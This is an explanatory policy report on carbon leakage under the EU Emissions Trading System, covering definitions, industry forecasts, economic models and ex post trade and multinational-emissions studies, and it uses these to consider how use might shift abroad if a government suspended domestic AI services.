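# Carbon leakage, border carbon adjustments and their use as a model for AI suspensions

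## What leakage is and why an AI suspension might cause it

When a government restricts an activity at home, some of that activity may move to other countries. Climate economists call this leakage. If a country charges its steelworks for the carbon dioxide they emit, it may import steel from foreign works that pay nothing, and the emissions from those works will offset part of the cut at home. A government that suspended domestic AI services would face a similar problem. It would want to know how much use would move to foreign services, and whether a border measure could prevent this.

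Climate policy offers about twenty years of experience with the question. The European Union began charging industry for its emissions in 2005 and has now begun to charge for the emissions from producing certain imports. The parallel with AI is seriously limited, because a carbon price makes domestic production more expensive but leaves most producers in business, while a suspension permits no domestic supply.

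### The leakage rate

The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as a ratio:

L = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and causes a rise of 15 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 15/100, or 15%, and world emissions fall by 85 tonnes. More generally, if the leakage rate is L, world emissions fall by 1 − L times the country's cut.

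At a leakage rate of 0%, foreign emissions don't change, so the whole domestic cut counts. At 100%, foreign emissions rise by as much as domestic emissions fall, so the total stays the same. Above 100%, total emissions rise, which can happen if production moves to dirtier plants. Below 0%, foreign emissions fall as well. For example, a cut of 100 tonnes at home and 5 abroad gives a rate of −5% and a total cut of 105 tonnes. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found rates from −8.25% to 90% across 25 modelling studies.

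The acceptable level of leakage is partly a political matter. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* considers a policy that cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home but adds 95 tonnes abroad. Few policymakers would want to defend such a small net benefit. If the policy adds only 20 or 30 tonnes abroad, most of the benefit remains, but the policy may still fail politically if debate focuses on the leakage.

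The formula is harder to apply than it looks, because both of its terms are measured against the emissions that would have occurred without the policy. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, gives the IPCC's 2014 wording, which measures the domestic reduction "relative to a baseline" of this kind. The rise abroad needs a baseline too. If Turkish cement output grows after a European carbon price takes effect, some of the growth may come from a building boom in Turkey, and only the part that the carbon price caused is leakage.

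Resources for the Future also warns against treating lost production as equivalent to carbon leakage. Suppose a steelworks that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel loses 50 tonnes of orders, all to a foreign rival. If the rival emits 1 tonne per tonne of steel, foreign emissions rise by 50 tonnes while domestic emissions fall by 100, so the carbon leakage rate is 50%. If the rival emits 3 tonnes, the rate is 150%. The steelworks' owners and workers will care about the lost orders in either case, which is one reason people so often describe competitiveness concerns as leakage.

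### How emissions move abroad

The most familiar route is lost sales. A carbon price raises a cement maker's costs, the firm raises its prices, and some customers switch to a foreign supplier that doesn't pay a carbon price. The foreign plant then produces more and emits more. IGES, a Japanese environmental research institute, treats this as a short-term effect and distinguishes it from moved investment, where a firm puts its capital into a country with weaker climate rules. For instance, an owner might keep an old furnace running at home and build its replacement abroad. The German Environment Agency, Umweltbundesamt (2018), makes the same distinction between changes in production volumes and production capacity. Moved investment takes longer to appear in the figures and is probably harder to reverse, since a new plant will keep running after the policy that prompted the move has changed.

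Leakage can also happen through fuel prices, even if no firm loses a customer or moves a factory. If a large group of countries burns less coal and gas, world demand falls, prices drop, and users elsewhere burn more. A charge on imported goods can do little about this, because much of the extra burning may happen in power stations and home boilers whose output never crosses a border.

The spread of clean technology reduces leakage and can even make it negative. A carbon price gives firms a reason to develop cleaner processes, which firms in countries without a carbon price may then adopt. Income effects are less direct and can raise or lower leakage. A country that wins new steel orders grows richer and uses more energy, while a country that depends on coal exports grows poorer and uses less.

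Chen and colleagues add a fifth category, internal leakage, which matters for AI. It occurs when a badly designed policy covers only some of the firms in a sector and emissions shift to the others. Some of this shift happens inside the regulated territory, so that part falls outside the strict definition of carbon leakage.

### How the EU prices carbon and protects its industry

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has applied to power stations and energy-intensive industry since 2005. According to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, the system expanded to aviation in 2012 and shipping in 2024, and emissions from the covered sectors have fallen by more than half since 2005. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* reports that the system covers around 35% of the EU's total emissions.

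The EU caps the total emissions of these sectors and lowers the cap each year. It issues allowances within the cap, each permitting the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Firms buy allowances at auction or from one another. According to the European Commission's guide to the system, each firm must report its emissions every year and surrender enough allowances to cover them, or pay a heavy fine. A firm saves money by cutting emissions when avoiding a tonne costs less than an allowance, and it can sell any allowances it no longer needs.

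The market sets the EU carbon price, which varies a good deal. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, records a fall of 29% over three months in early 2026. In July, RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, reported a low of about €77 a tonne and a recovery towards €86. This price determines the cost disadvantage of a steelmaker whose foreign rivals pay nothing for carbon.

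The EU's first response to that disadvantage was free allocation, which gives exposed firms some of their allowances without charge. *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the method. For each product, the EU calculates a benchmark, the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of installations. In the sectors most at risk, a factory receives free allowances for its output at the benchmark rate. A factory that emits more per tonne than the benchmark has to buy the rest.

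A hypothetical factory makes 1,000 tonnes of a product and emits 1,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The benchmark is 1.5 free allowances per tonne of product, and an allowance costs €80. The factory therefore receives 1,500 free allowances and buys the other 300 for €24,000. Without free allocation, it would pay €144,000. It still has a reason to cut emissions, since each tonne it avoids saves it €80. But it is at much less risk of losing customers to a foreign rival, because free allocation cuts its carbon cost per tonne of product from €144 to €24.

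This protection is expensive. The European Commission values the free allowances of 2013 to 2025 at around €255 billion, and López Hernández puts auction revenue over the same years at more than €258 billion, so the EU gave away nearly as much as it sold. Until 2012, according to Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, power producers and carbon-intensive industries received free allowances for more than they emitted. Findings of little leakage in that period may therefore partly reflect how little carbon cost there was to escape.

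A border carbon adjustment addresses the same disadvantage by keeping the domestic carbon price and charging importers a matching price for the emissions released in making the imported good (its embedded emissions). *Border Carbon Adjustments* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes the aim as making domestic and foreign producers pay the same price for the carbon in traded goods. The adjustment does not try to equalise the price of the goods themselves. A foreign steelworks that emits half as much per tonne as a domestic one should pay about half as much at the border, and one that already pays a carbon price at home may get credit for it.

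Governments tend to apply such charges to basic materials such as steel, aluminium and cement. According to Burton and colleagues, this is because these materials have high emissions for their value, are widely traded and sell at prices set by world markets. A car or a washing machine, by contrast, contains parts from many countries, and the emissions from those parts are hard to trace. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen. The EU is reducing the free emission allowances it gives producers of these goods in steps and will end them in 2034.

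### AI suspensions and AI leakage

An AI suspension is an order that temporarily stops the provision of a class of AI systems in the issuing government's territory. AI leakage is AI use or development that moves abroad because of a domestic restriction. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) coined the phrase in *AI Cap-and-Trade* for a narrower case, in which AI companies relocate to avoid paying for computing allowances under a trading scheme. Under a suspension, AI use can also move abroad without the users relocating.

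The formula for carbon leakage also applies to AI suspensions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspension ends 100 million requests a day to domestic services, and that users send 60 million of them to foreign services instead. The leakage rate is then 60%. Users send some of the other 40 million to older or weaker domestic systems that the suspension still allows, and stop making the rest.

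Counting requests is a weaker measure of leakage than counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, while a request to one AI system may be far riskier than a request to another. If the foreign services in this example carry twice the risk per request, the leakage rate for risk is 120%, and the suspension has increased the danger it was meant to reduce. If they carry half the risk, the rate is 30%. The steel example had the same structure, but steelmakers can measure emissions per tonne of steel, and there is no comparable agreed measure of risk per request.

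A price and a prohibition leave customers with different choices. The carbon price added €24 to the cost of a tonne of product at the factory with free allowances, so a buyer could stay by paying a little more. Under a suspension, a buyer cannot keep the suspended service at any price and must choose a permitted domestic system, a foreign one, or none. The number of users who go abroad therefore depends heavily on how good the permitted systems are, and the carbon record provides little evidence about this.

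Distance also protects heavy industry more than it protects AI. Sijm and colleagues (2004), as reported in the IPCC's review, concluded that carbon leakage was unlikely to be substantial in practice because transport costs, local market conditions, product variety and incomplete information favour local production. An AI service that runs over the internet has almost no transport cost. A user may be able to change supplier in an afternoon, though a company that has built its software around one provider will need longer.

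The other carbon channels have possible counterparts in AI, though these are all inferences. An AI developer might put its next data centre in a country without a suspension. If a large country's demand for AI computing fell, chips and rented computing time could become cheaper elsewhere, much as coal does when demand for it falls. That would depend on whether the order also stopped domestic data centres from serving foreign customers, since otherwise their owners could sell their capacity abroad.

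*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulators can control AI systems in use, notes that a domestic regulator has direct authority over providers and users inside its territory but no direct authority outside it. Foreign providers come under its rules only when they sell into the territory or operate there. An official has to decide whether a suspension order binds only domestic companies or every company that serves domestic users. Switching to a foreign service is legal if the order binds only domestic companies. If it binds every company that serves domestic users, switching is evasion, and the problem becomes how to enforce the order.

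Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict in either case. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counts more than two million public models on the hosting site Hugging Face by 2025. It argues that severe restrictions without a supervised alternative would push demand towards offshore providers and informal channels, where regulators would see less of it. This prediction is plausible, but it is not based on a measured leakage rate.

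The closest real case came on 12 June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it took both models offline. Its older models stayed available, as TechnoMag's *US Government Orders Anthropic to Cut Off Top AI Models* reported, and Anthropic argued that rival products such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had much the same capabilities that had worried the government.

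A customer who lost Fable 5 could turn to an older Anthropic model or to another American company. This most resembles internal carbon leakage, where a rule covers one firm and business moves to other firms in the same country, so the episode cannot show how many users would go abroad if the whole class of systems were unavailable. It does show that customers react, since Shafaqna's *Europe looks to break free from US AI reliance*, summarising a Reuters report, describes large European firms speeding up efforts to spread their risk among several AI suppliers and taking more interest in local ones.

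The amount of leakage also depends on which country acts. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Most other states already buy their most capable AI from abroad. If one of them suspended only its domestic providers, most of its supply would continue, so its order would have to cover foreign services from the first day. An American suspension would remove a large part of world supply, and users would find few substitutes of similar quality outside China.

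A border measure copied directly from carbon policy would be hard to apply in either kind of country. A border carbon adjustment charges importers the carbon price that domestic producers pay. Domestic providers under a suspension pay no price, because they may not sell at all. Treating foreign providers equally would therefore mean banning their sales too. A government that instead charged foreign providers for access would need another basis for setting the charge, and it would be letting foreign companies into a market it had closed to its own.

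## Forecasting leakage from industry warnings and economic models

A government has to rely on forecasts of leakage before its policy takes effect. Some come from the companies that would bear the cost, and others from economists' models. EU officials had both while writing the ETS rules for 2013 to 2020.

### What cement and steel producers predicted

The dispute was mainly about free allocation. MacDonald's *EU emission curbs stoke up steel firms* reported in December 2008 that the EU was proposing to give industry up to 80% of its allowances free in 2013 and none by 2020. The Commission accepted that some energy-intensive industries might need different treatment, but it had not said which ones.

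Cembureau, the European cement association, asked the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to study the proposal, according to CPI Worldwide's *Carbon leakage*. The study focused on clinker, which kilns make from limestone and mills grind into cement. Making clinker causes most of cement's emissions, and a cement company can import clinker and grind it at home. CemNet's *EC set to grant industry relief on carbon trading* gives BCG's main figures. Construction Briefing's *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans* (2008) reported that Cembureau's chief executive repeated the warning in Brussels a week before EU leaders discussed the plan.

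National associations made similar claims. CPI Worldwide's *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off* summarises a study that German cement producers commissioned from McKinsey, and CemNet's *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (2008) covers the British case. HeidelbergCement said it could replace its German plants with two new ones in China for €300 million, according to Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008).

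Steelmakers had started issuing warnings earlier. In its 2007 brochure *Combating Climate Change*, the European steel federation Eurofer called auctioning the "worst case scenario". Eurofer's president warned in January 2008 that production and jobs would move abroad, as Taylor reported in *EU steel industry warns Brussels on climate plan*. The head of the German steel industry's association said that no steelmaker would invest in Europe under the EU's plan, according to AFP's *EU Threatens 50,000 Jobs with CO2 Plan* (2008).

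The table shows what each forecast assumed. A dash means that the forecaster, as reported, gave no carbon price.

| Forecaster and date | Carbon price per tonne | Allocation rule | Predicted result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofer, 2007 | €10 | Auctioning | More than €3.3 billion in extra costs a year | Eurofer |
| German steel association, January 2008 | — | Full auctioning by 2020 | At least 50,000 German steel jobs in danger | AFP |
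| BCG for Cembureau, 2008 | €25 | No free allowances | About 80% of EU clinker production moves abroad | CemNet |
| McKinsey for German cement producers, about 2008 | — | Full auctioning by 2020 | Imports replace at least half of German clinker production | CPI Worldwide |
| HeidelbergCement, October 2008 | — | The company's worst case | €920 million in extra costs a year | Construction Briefing |
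| British Cement Association, November 2008 | £19.50, rising to £32 | Cement makers buy allowances from 2013 | More than 6,000 job losses | CemNet |
| Cembureau, December 2008 | €35 | Full auctioning in 2020 | EU clinker production ends, with 40,000 direct job losses | Construction Briefing |
| Eurofer, December 2008 | — | Steelmakers buy all their allowances | €50 billion to €100 billion in costs | MacDonald |

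Most of these figures describe costs or jobs, and estimating leakage from them requires further assumptions. Eurofer's €3.3 billion implies paying for 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about €17 for each of the 198 million tonnes of steel that Europe made in 2006. That doesn't show how many customers would leave if steel cost €17 a tonne more. Eurofer simply said that steelmakers could not pass the cost on.

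BCG's 80% is a share of production, so converting it to a leakage rate would also require knowing the emissions per tonne at foreign kilns. Cembureau claimed that European plants were the cleanest in the world and that global emissions would rise, which implies a leakage rate above 100%.

The warnings were also bargaining positions. Cembureau wanted the EU to recognise cement as vulnerable to leakage, and Eurofer wanted free allowances until other steel-producing countries accepted limits too. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to check their assumptions. *FAQ on cement EU ETS* (2017), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reports that a later BCG study for Cembureau, from 2011, concluded that full auctioning could "be beneficial for the cement industry" if importers had to pay as well. The 2008 forecast of ruin therefore seems to have depended heavily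 on the assumption that importers would pay nothing.

### How a model produces a leakage rate

Economists deal with the baseline problem by running a model twice, once without the carbon price and once with it. They calculate the leakage rate from the differences between the runs, which show how much the carbon price cuts emissions at home and raises them abroad. A building boom in Turkey can't distort this comparison, because it appears in both runs or in neither. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model's description of how firms and buyers respond.

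A general equilibrium model covers the whole economy. Modellers start from a database of what each region produced, traded and burned in a base year, and set the model's parameters to reproduce that year. They then usually impose an emissions cut on one region. The model raises the carbon price until the region meets its target, and adjusts other prices until supply equals demand in every market, including those for coal, oil and gas. Its leakage rate can therefore include leakage through fuel prices as well as through lost sales.

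A single-sector model describes one industry in more detail. The modeller usually sets the carbon price directly, and the model calculates costs, sales and emissions in each region. For example, *Leakage from climate policies and border tax adjustment*, by Demailly and Quirion, models a tax of €15 a tonne on cement in the countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, apart from the United States and Australia. The model includes transport costs, capacity shortages and decisions to build new plants. But single-sector models normally take world fuel prices as given, so they miss leakage through those prices.

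Any such model needs a rule for how buyers react when domestic goods become dearer. General equilibrium models commonly treat domestic and imported steel as similar but not identical products, and describe the ease of swapping them with a number called the Armington elasticity, σ:

M/D = k × (P_D/P_M)^σ

M and D are the quantities of imported and domestic goods that buyers choose, P_M and P_D are their prices, and k is a constant taken from the base year. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the domestic price raises the ratio of imports to domestic goods by about 2%.

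In an invented example, a country uses 90 tonnes of domestic steel and 10 tonnes of imported steel, and making each tonne emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide. A carbon price raises the domestic price by 10% and leads domestic steelworks to cut their emissions per tonne by 10%. Total steel use and the price of imports stay the same. If σ is 2, imports rise by 1.85 tonnes and domestic emissions fall by 10.7 tonnes, so the leakage rate is 17%. If buyers switch to imports more readily and σ is 8, the same policy raises imports by 9.24 tonnes and cuts domestic emissions by 17.3 tonnes, so the leakage rate is 53%.

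Modellers take these elasticities from past trade. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Justin Caron's argument that this heavily constrains the leakage rates that general equilibrium models can produce. A forecaster of AI leakage would have much less past trade to use and would probably have to guess the elasticities.

### What the models forecast

The review by Chen and colleagues is the most recent attempt to pool the forecasts. On 27 May 2024 they searched Scopus (1,170 results) and Web of Science (597 results) for English-language journal articles on emissions trading and carbon leakage. After removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they kept 79 studies, of which 41 were ex ante (forecasts) and 38 ex post (measurements made after a policy took effect). They then dropped the ex post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, which left 64 studies. They didn't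 check the ex ante models in a similar way because no standard test exists for them.

The mean leakage rate across the 25 modelling studies with comparable rates is 27.27%, with a range from −8.25% to 90%. The review describes the mean as illustrative and warns against applying it to other trading systems. It also seems unsuitable as a forecast for a new policy, since the studies cover quite different problems, from leakage across the whole EU economy to leakage from electricity in a few American states.

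*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), an earlier review, gave lower figures. It collected 310 estimates from 25 studies and found a typical range of 5% to 25% without a border charge. The working-paper version (2013) puts the mean at 14%. The sample was narrower than Chen and colleagues' because it included only studies that modelled a border charge, and 14 of the 25 came from one special issue of a journal. The working paper also warns that modellers compare their results with published ones and can adjust their settings. If they do, agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks.

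The reviews disagree about whether general equilibrium models give higher or lower leakage rates than other models. Chen and colleagues found rates about 17 percentage points lower in general equilibrium models, after allowing for differences such as the carbon price and the share of world emissions covered. Branger and Quirion found higher rates in these models and suggested that leakage through fuel prices might be the reason.

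Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models that don't use general equilibrium. They made up 36% of the studies in Chen and colleagues' sample, and often covered only energy or one carbon-intensive industry, where leakage may be unusually high. They also left out the adjustments elsewhere in the economy that can dampen leakage. In Branger and Quirion's sample, such models supplied about a fifth of the estimates, which Chen and colleagues describe as particularly low. An official comparing two forecasts would learn more from which industries they cover and whether they include fuel prices than from the type of model.

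Industry can also lose a lot of production even when the leakage rate is low. In the sample from Branger and Quirion's working paper, single-sector models predicted that heavy industry's output would fall by 8% to 15%, while most general equilibrium models predicted a fall of 0% to 3%. Ministers who care about steel jobs could reasonably prefer different models from ministers who care about world emissions.

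Pooled estimates show a smaller effect from import substitution than the steel example does. Branger and Quirion found that moving from low to high elasticities added 3.8 percentage points to the leakage rate. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but few of their estimates included the information needed to test for one. Chen and colleagues also found almost no relation between the carbon price and the leakage rate, which is plausible because a higher price increases both the cut at home and the rise abroad.

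### Where the forecasts went wrong

The industries that had warned about full auctioning never faced it. In 2009 the EU listed 151 sectors as exposed to leakage and promised them free allowances up to their benchmarks. *Carbon leakage and the future of the EU ETS market* (de Bruyn, Nelissen and Koopman, 2013) attributes 95% of industrial emissions to these sectors. The officials who drew up the list had assumed a carbon price of €30 a tonne, but the price fell below €3 in January 2013, the first month of the new phase.

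In a study commissioned by the European Climate Foundation, De Bruyn and colleagues redid the calculation with a carbon price of €12, fewer allowances for firms to buy and more countries in the system. The list then covered only 10% of industrial emissions. So the EU had protected much of its industry against a cost that was very small at the time.

Models can also err by holding technology fixed. Suppose that the domestic steelworks in the steel example cannot reduce their emissions per tonne. Their emissions then fall only when they lose sales, and foreign steelworks produce each lost tonne with the same emissions, so the leakage rate is 100% whether σ is 2 or 8. Real steelworks can cut their emissions per tonne somewhat, and Chen and colleagues note that the models, which are typically static, often miss changes in technology.

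Most models also leave out transport costs, which matter a great deal for a heavy, cheap product like cement. If a hypothetical kiln emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, a carbon price of €25 adds €20 to its cost per tonne. If a foreign rival has the same production costs before the carbon price but pays €30 to deliver a tonne, the domestic kiln still has the lower price. A model that omits the €30 would predict that the order goes abroad. Elasticities estimated from past trade may partly reflect transport costs, since past buyers paid them too.

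Omissions can also make forecasts too low. Models often assume that capital stays where it is, so they cannot show firms building their next plant abroad, and some ex post studies have since found firms doing this.

Cembureau's prediction that a €35 carbon price and full auctioning would end EU clinker production remains untested, because neither condition held when the new phase began. Umweltbundesamt's *Entwicklung der Zementklinkerproduktion im Rahmen des EU-ETS* (2025), a German government study of clinker output, found that production rose between 2013 and 2017 in most of the countries it covered. The kilns were still receiving free allowances, so this doesn't refute the prediction. The carbon price has since risen to more than twice €35, but cement makers still receive some free allowances. By the time these end, importers will be paying a carbon charge too, so the situation BCG modelled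 in 2008 may never arise.

Eurofer claimed in its 2007 brochure that the ETS was in many cases simply exporting emissions to countries such as China. Researchers could test this claim because it was about the system as it then stood. Studies of trade in the system's early phases have found little sign of this, so the claim looks wrong, at least for trade.

Other warnings are hard to test. *EU carbon draft may kill steel* (2010), a news report published after the EU agreed to free allocation, quotes a steel industry spokesman named Eggert as saying that leakage "takes years or decades" and is hard to reverse once it starts. He may be right, since steelworks last a long time and owners rarely choose a new site. But he gave no date or quantity, so production figures from the following years could not have proved him wrong.

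## Measuring leakage under the EU emissions trading system

Economists have looked for leakage under the EU ETS, which began in 2005, mainly in data on trade, multinational companies' emissions and investment abroad. Most studies found little or no leakage through trade or within multinational companies. The evidence on investment is more limited but more worrying.

Unlike modellers, researchers who use real records cannot rerun the same years without a carbon price, so they need another baseline. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that came under the carbon price with the change in a similar group that did not. If imports of regulated goods rose by 10% and imports of other goods by 7%, researchers attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the carbon price. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the carbon price.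 Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the policy started, but they must assume the groups would have continued to do so.

The period also matters, because the carbon price varied widely and nearly all the measurements come from years when it was low. Phase 1 of the ETS (2005 to 2007) was a trial. Firms could not save spare allowances for Phase 2 (2008 to 2012), so the spot price crashed once it became clear that there were too many. Phase 3 ran from 2013 to 2020, and Phase 4 began in 2021. The price rose from about €3 a tonne in 2013 to about €80 in January 2022 (Kuusi and Wang, 2022, *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*).

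### Imports and exports

If a carbon price drives customers to foreign producers, the EU should import more or export less. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016), in *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries*, looked for this effect over Phases 1 and 2 in cement and steel, the two manufacturing industries with the highest emissions. They had no comparison group, so they tested whether the EU's net imports (imports minus exports) followed the rises and falls of the carbon price.

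*Understanding the impacts and limitations of the current instrument mix in detail*, a research report on European industry, sets out the same test step by step. In simplified form, the equation is:

N(t) = α × P(t−3) + β × E(t−3) + γ × B(t−3) + error

N is net imports in month t, and P is the carbon price three months earlier. E is demand in the EU, which the report approximates with construction activity for cement and industrial output for steel. B is industrial output in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. If the carbon price causes leakage, α should be positive. The monthly data run from January 2004, when traders could already buy allowances for future delivery, to December 2012.

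Branger and colleagues used two statistical techniques, and both indicated that demand at home and abroad drove net imports and that the carbon price did not.

Controlling for demand was necessary because net imports of cement and steel rose and fell with it. Cement net imports peaked in March 2007 at a rate of 20 million tonnes a year, and steel net imports peaked that summer at 33 million. European industry was booming in 2007 and the spot price of carbon was very low, so a simple comparison with 2004 could have led someone to blame the ETS for an increase that demand better explains. After the financial crisis cut demand at home, the EU became a net exporter of both.

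The test assumes that firms treat the market price of a free allowance as a cost of production. An economist would do so, because a firm that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, but managers may not. The report concedes that if firms counted only the allowances they had to buy, no effect on trade could be expected, since both industries had received far more than they needed. A lag of three months is also too short to detect the building or closing of plants, and Branger and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run.

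*Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) combined a global trade database with administrative data from the ETS to test whether higher emission costs had changed trade in manufacturing as a whole. It measured trade both in money and in embodied carbon, another term for embedded emissions. The working-paper version (2017) describes four alternative measures of how strict the policy was. The study found no evidence of leakage with any of these measures.

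Their trade data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011, as Kuusi and Wang point out. The ETS had not started in 2004, and the spot price had crashed by 2007. Only 2011 had a meaningful carbon price, and even that was about €15 a tonne in the first half of the year, so a small response could easily have gone unnoticed.

Kuusi and Wang found leakage in annual data from 2000 to 2018 for 60 countries and 14 manufacturing industries. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them. For each pair of countries, industry and year, they recorded whether the importer, the exporter, both or neither were in the ETS. They then compared trade between ETS and non-ETS countries with other trade, after allowing for changes that affected a whole country or a whole industry in a given year.

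The table gives the percentage changes implied by their coefficients. The combined estimate treats an increase in imports and an equal decrease in exports as the same effect. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of trade | Combined estimate | Imports into the ETS | Exports from the ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +5.0%* | +0.9% | −8.3%* |
| Carbon dioxide per dollar of goods | +3.6%* | +1.2%* | −6.0%* |
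| Total embodied carbon dioxide | +12.2%* | +9.4%* | −14.3%* |

The 12% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 19%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Much of it comes from the export column, and part of that is a fall in the carbon released per dollar of European exports, which the ETS was meant to achieve. The fall in the value of exports is more concerning, because foreign plants with no carbon price may have taken those sales.

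The import column is harder to interpret. If the value of imports rose by 0.9% and their carbon per dollar by 1.2%, total embodied carbon should have risen by about 2%, but the estimate is 9.4%. The three rows come from separate regressions that weight large and small trade flows differently, so the changes in value and carbon per dollar need not combine to give exactly the estimated total. Still, the gap is large enough that the 9.4% is weak evidence on its own.

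Kuusi and Wang's estimates don't really support their further conclusion that leakage became stronger in the later phases. Embodied carbon was 13% higher in Phase 2 but 2% lower in Phase 3, and the Phase 3 figure is not statistically significant. The increase in carbon per dollar was about 2% in every phase.

Their estimates for separate industries appear to conflict with the cement study. They found that the ETS raised the value of trade in non-metallic minerals, a group that includes cement, glass and ceramics, by about 21%, but they warn that results at this level of detail are hard to interpret. Both findings could be right, because the group is much broader than cement and their data continue for six years after the cement study's data end.

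None of these percentages is a leakage rate. To calculate one, a researcher would need to convert them to tonnes. Suppose, with invented figures, that imports would have contained 100 million tonnes of embodied carbon dioxide without the ETS, and that the ETS raised this by 9%, or 9 million tonnes. The leakage rate through imports would be 10% if the ETS also cut domestic emissions by 90 million tonnes, but 30% if it cut them by only 30 million tonnes.

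An earlier dispute shows how easily trade data can mislead. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) found that in countries that had accepted emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, domestic emissions fell by about 7% while net imports of embodied carbon rose by about 14%. Branger and colleagues calculate that this implies a leakage rate of about 100%. They doubt that figure because most of the net imports came from China, which joined the World Trade Organization at about the time most developed countries ratified the protocol. They add that few countries outside the ETS had done much to cut industrial emissions, so leakage should have been clearest in the EU's imports. But when Aichele and Felbermayr accounted for EU membership separately, they found that it did not raise carbon imports.

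The ETS may even have shifted trade towards its members. In *Partner Selection and the EU ETS*, De Santis, Guerriero and colleagues used trade data for 1995 to 2020 and found that imports between ETS members rose by 11% to 33% relative to non-participants, with larger increases in phases with a higher carbon price. They suggest that firms prefer suppliers under the same rules because policy is then more predictable. However, the increase may partly reflect EU enlargement, since ten countries joined in 2004, a year before the ETS began, and membership promotes trade for many other reasons.

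Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three trade studies, one of which appears to be the journal version of Kuusi and Wang's paper. The average effect is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Because they had converted the results to percentage changes, this seems to mean that carbon pricing raised the trade measures by about 3%, with a plausible range from a 3% fall to a 9% rise. That range comfortably includes zero, but also an increase large enough for a steelmaker to notice.

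### Emissions within multinational companies

A multinational with plants in Germany and India, for example, can respond to a carbon price by shifting production from Germany to India, without losing customers. It has already paid to set up abroad, so it ought to be among the first to move emissions.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli et al., 2021) tested this with emissions figures, broken down by country or region, that companies had reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit organisation that collects climate data for investors. The sample covers 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014. Of these, 261 owned at least one plant in the ETS, and the rest served as the comparison group. Many companies in the comparison group also operated in Europe, but their plants were too small for the ETS or did not carry out activities that it covers.

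The researchers calculated the European share of each company's worldwide emissions and tracked it from year to year. If regulated companies were moving emissions out of Europe, their European share should have fallen relative to that of the others. The test is cautious because the share can also fall without leakage. For example, if a company cuts its emissions from 50 to 40 tonnes in Europe and from 50 to 45 tonnes elsewhere, its European share falls from 50% to 47%.

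Across all companies, the share fell 0.4 percentage points a year faster in regulated companies than in the others. The 95% interval runs from a relative fall of about 1.3 points a year to a relative rise of about 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For manufacturers that the EU considered at risk of leakage, the estimate was a relative rise of 0.1 points a year, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.7. These intervals leave room for large effects, since a relative fall of 1.3 points a year would add up to about 9 points over seven years.

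Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also express their result as a leakage rate, and rule out anything above 14%. This means that for every 100 tonnes that regulated companies cut in Europe because of the ETS, emissions at their own sites outside Europe rose by at most 14 tonnes. In fact, the researchers found that these companies had cut emissions outside Europe as well, possibly because a company that develops a cleaner process for its German plant can use it in India too.

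Reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project is voluntary, so it might attract companies with better emissions records. The researchers compared the reported European emissions with the verified ETS records and found that they matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. They also found that reporting companies were much larger than other regulated multinationals, but the two groups' emissions had changed at a similar pace.

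The comparison group is a weaker part of the study. Among companies with some emissions in Europe, the regulated ones emitted an average of 5.7 million tonnes a year there, and the unregulated ones only 0.07 million. The researchers allow for differences in industry, and they study changes, which removes any fixed difference in size. But a company with several power stations or steelworks may have responded to the recession of 2008 and 2009 quite differently from one with a few small factories, regardless of the carbon price.

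The multinationals may also differ from one another. According to World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, a column on research into the ETS, the system cut European emissions but led to more carbon-intensive imports, and foreign-owned firms were better placed to reorganise production to avoid the system. If so, an average across all companies could hide leakage among foreign-owned ones.

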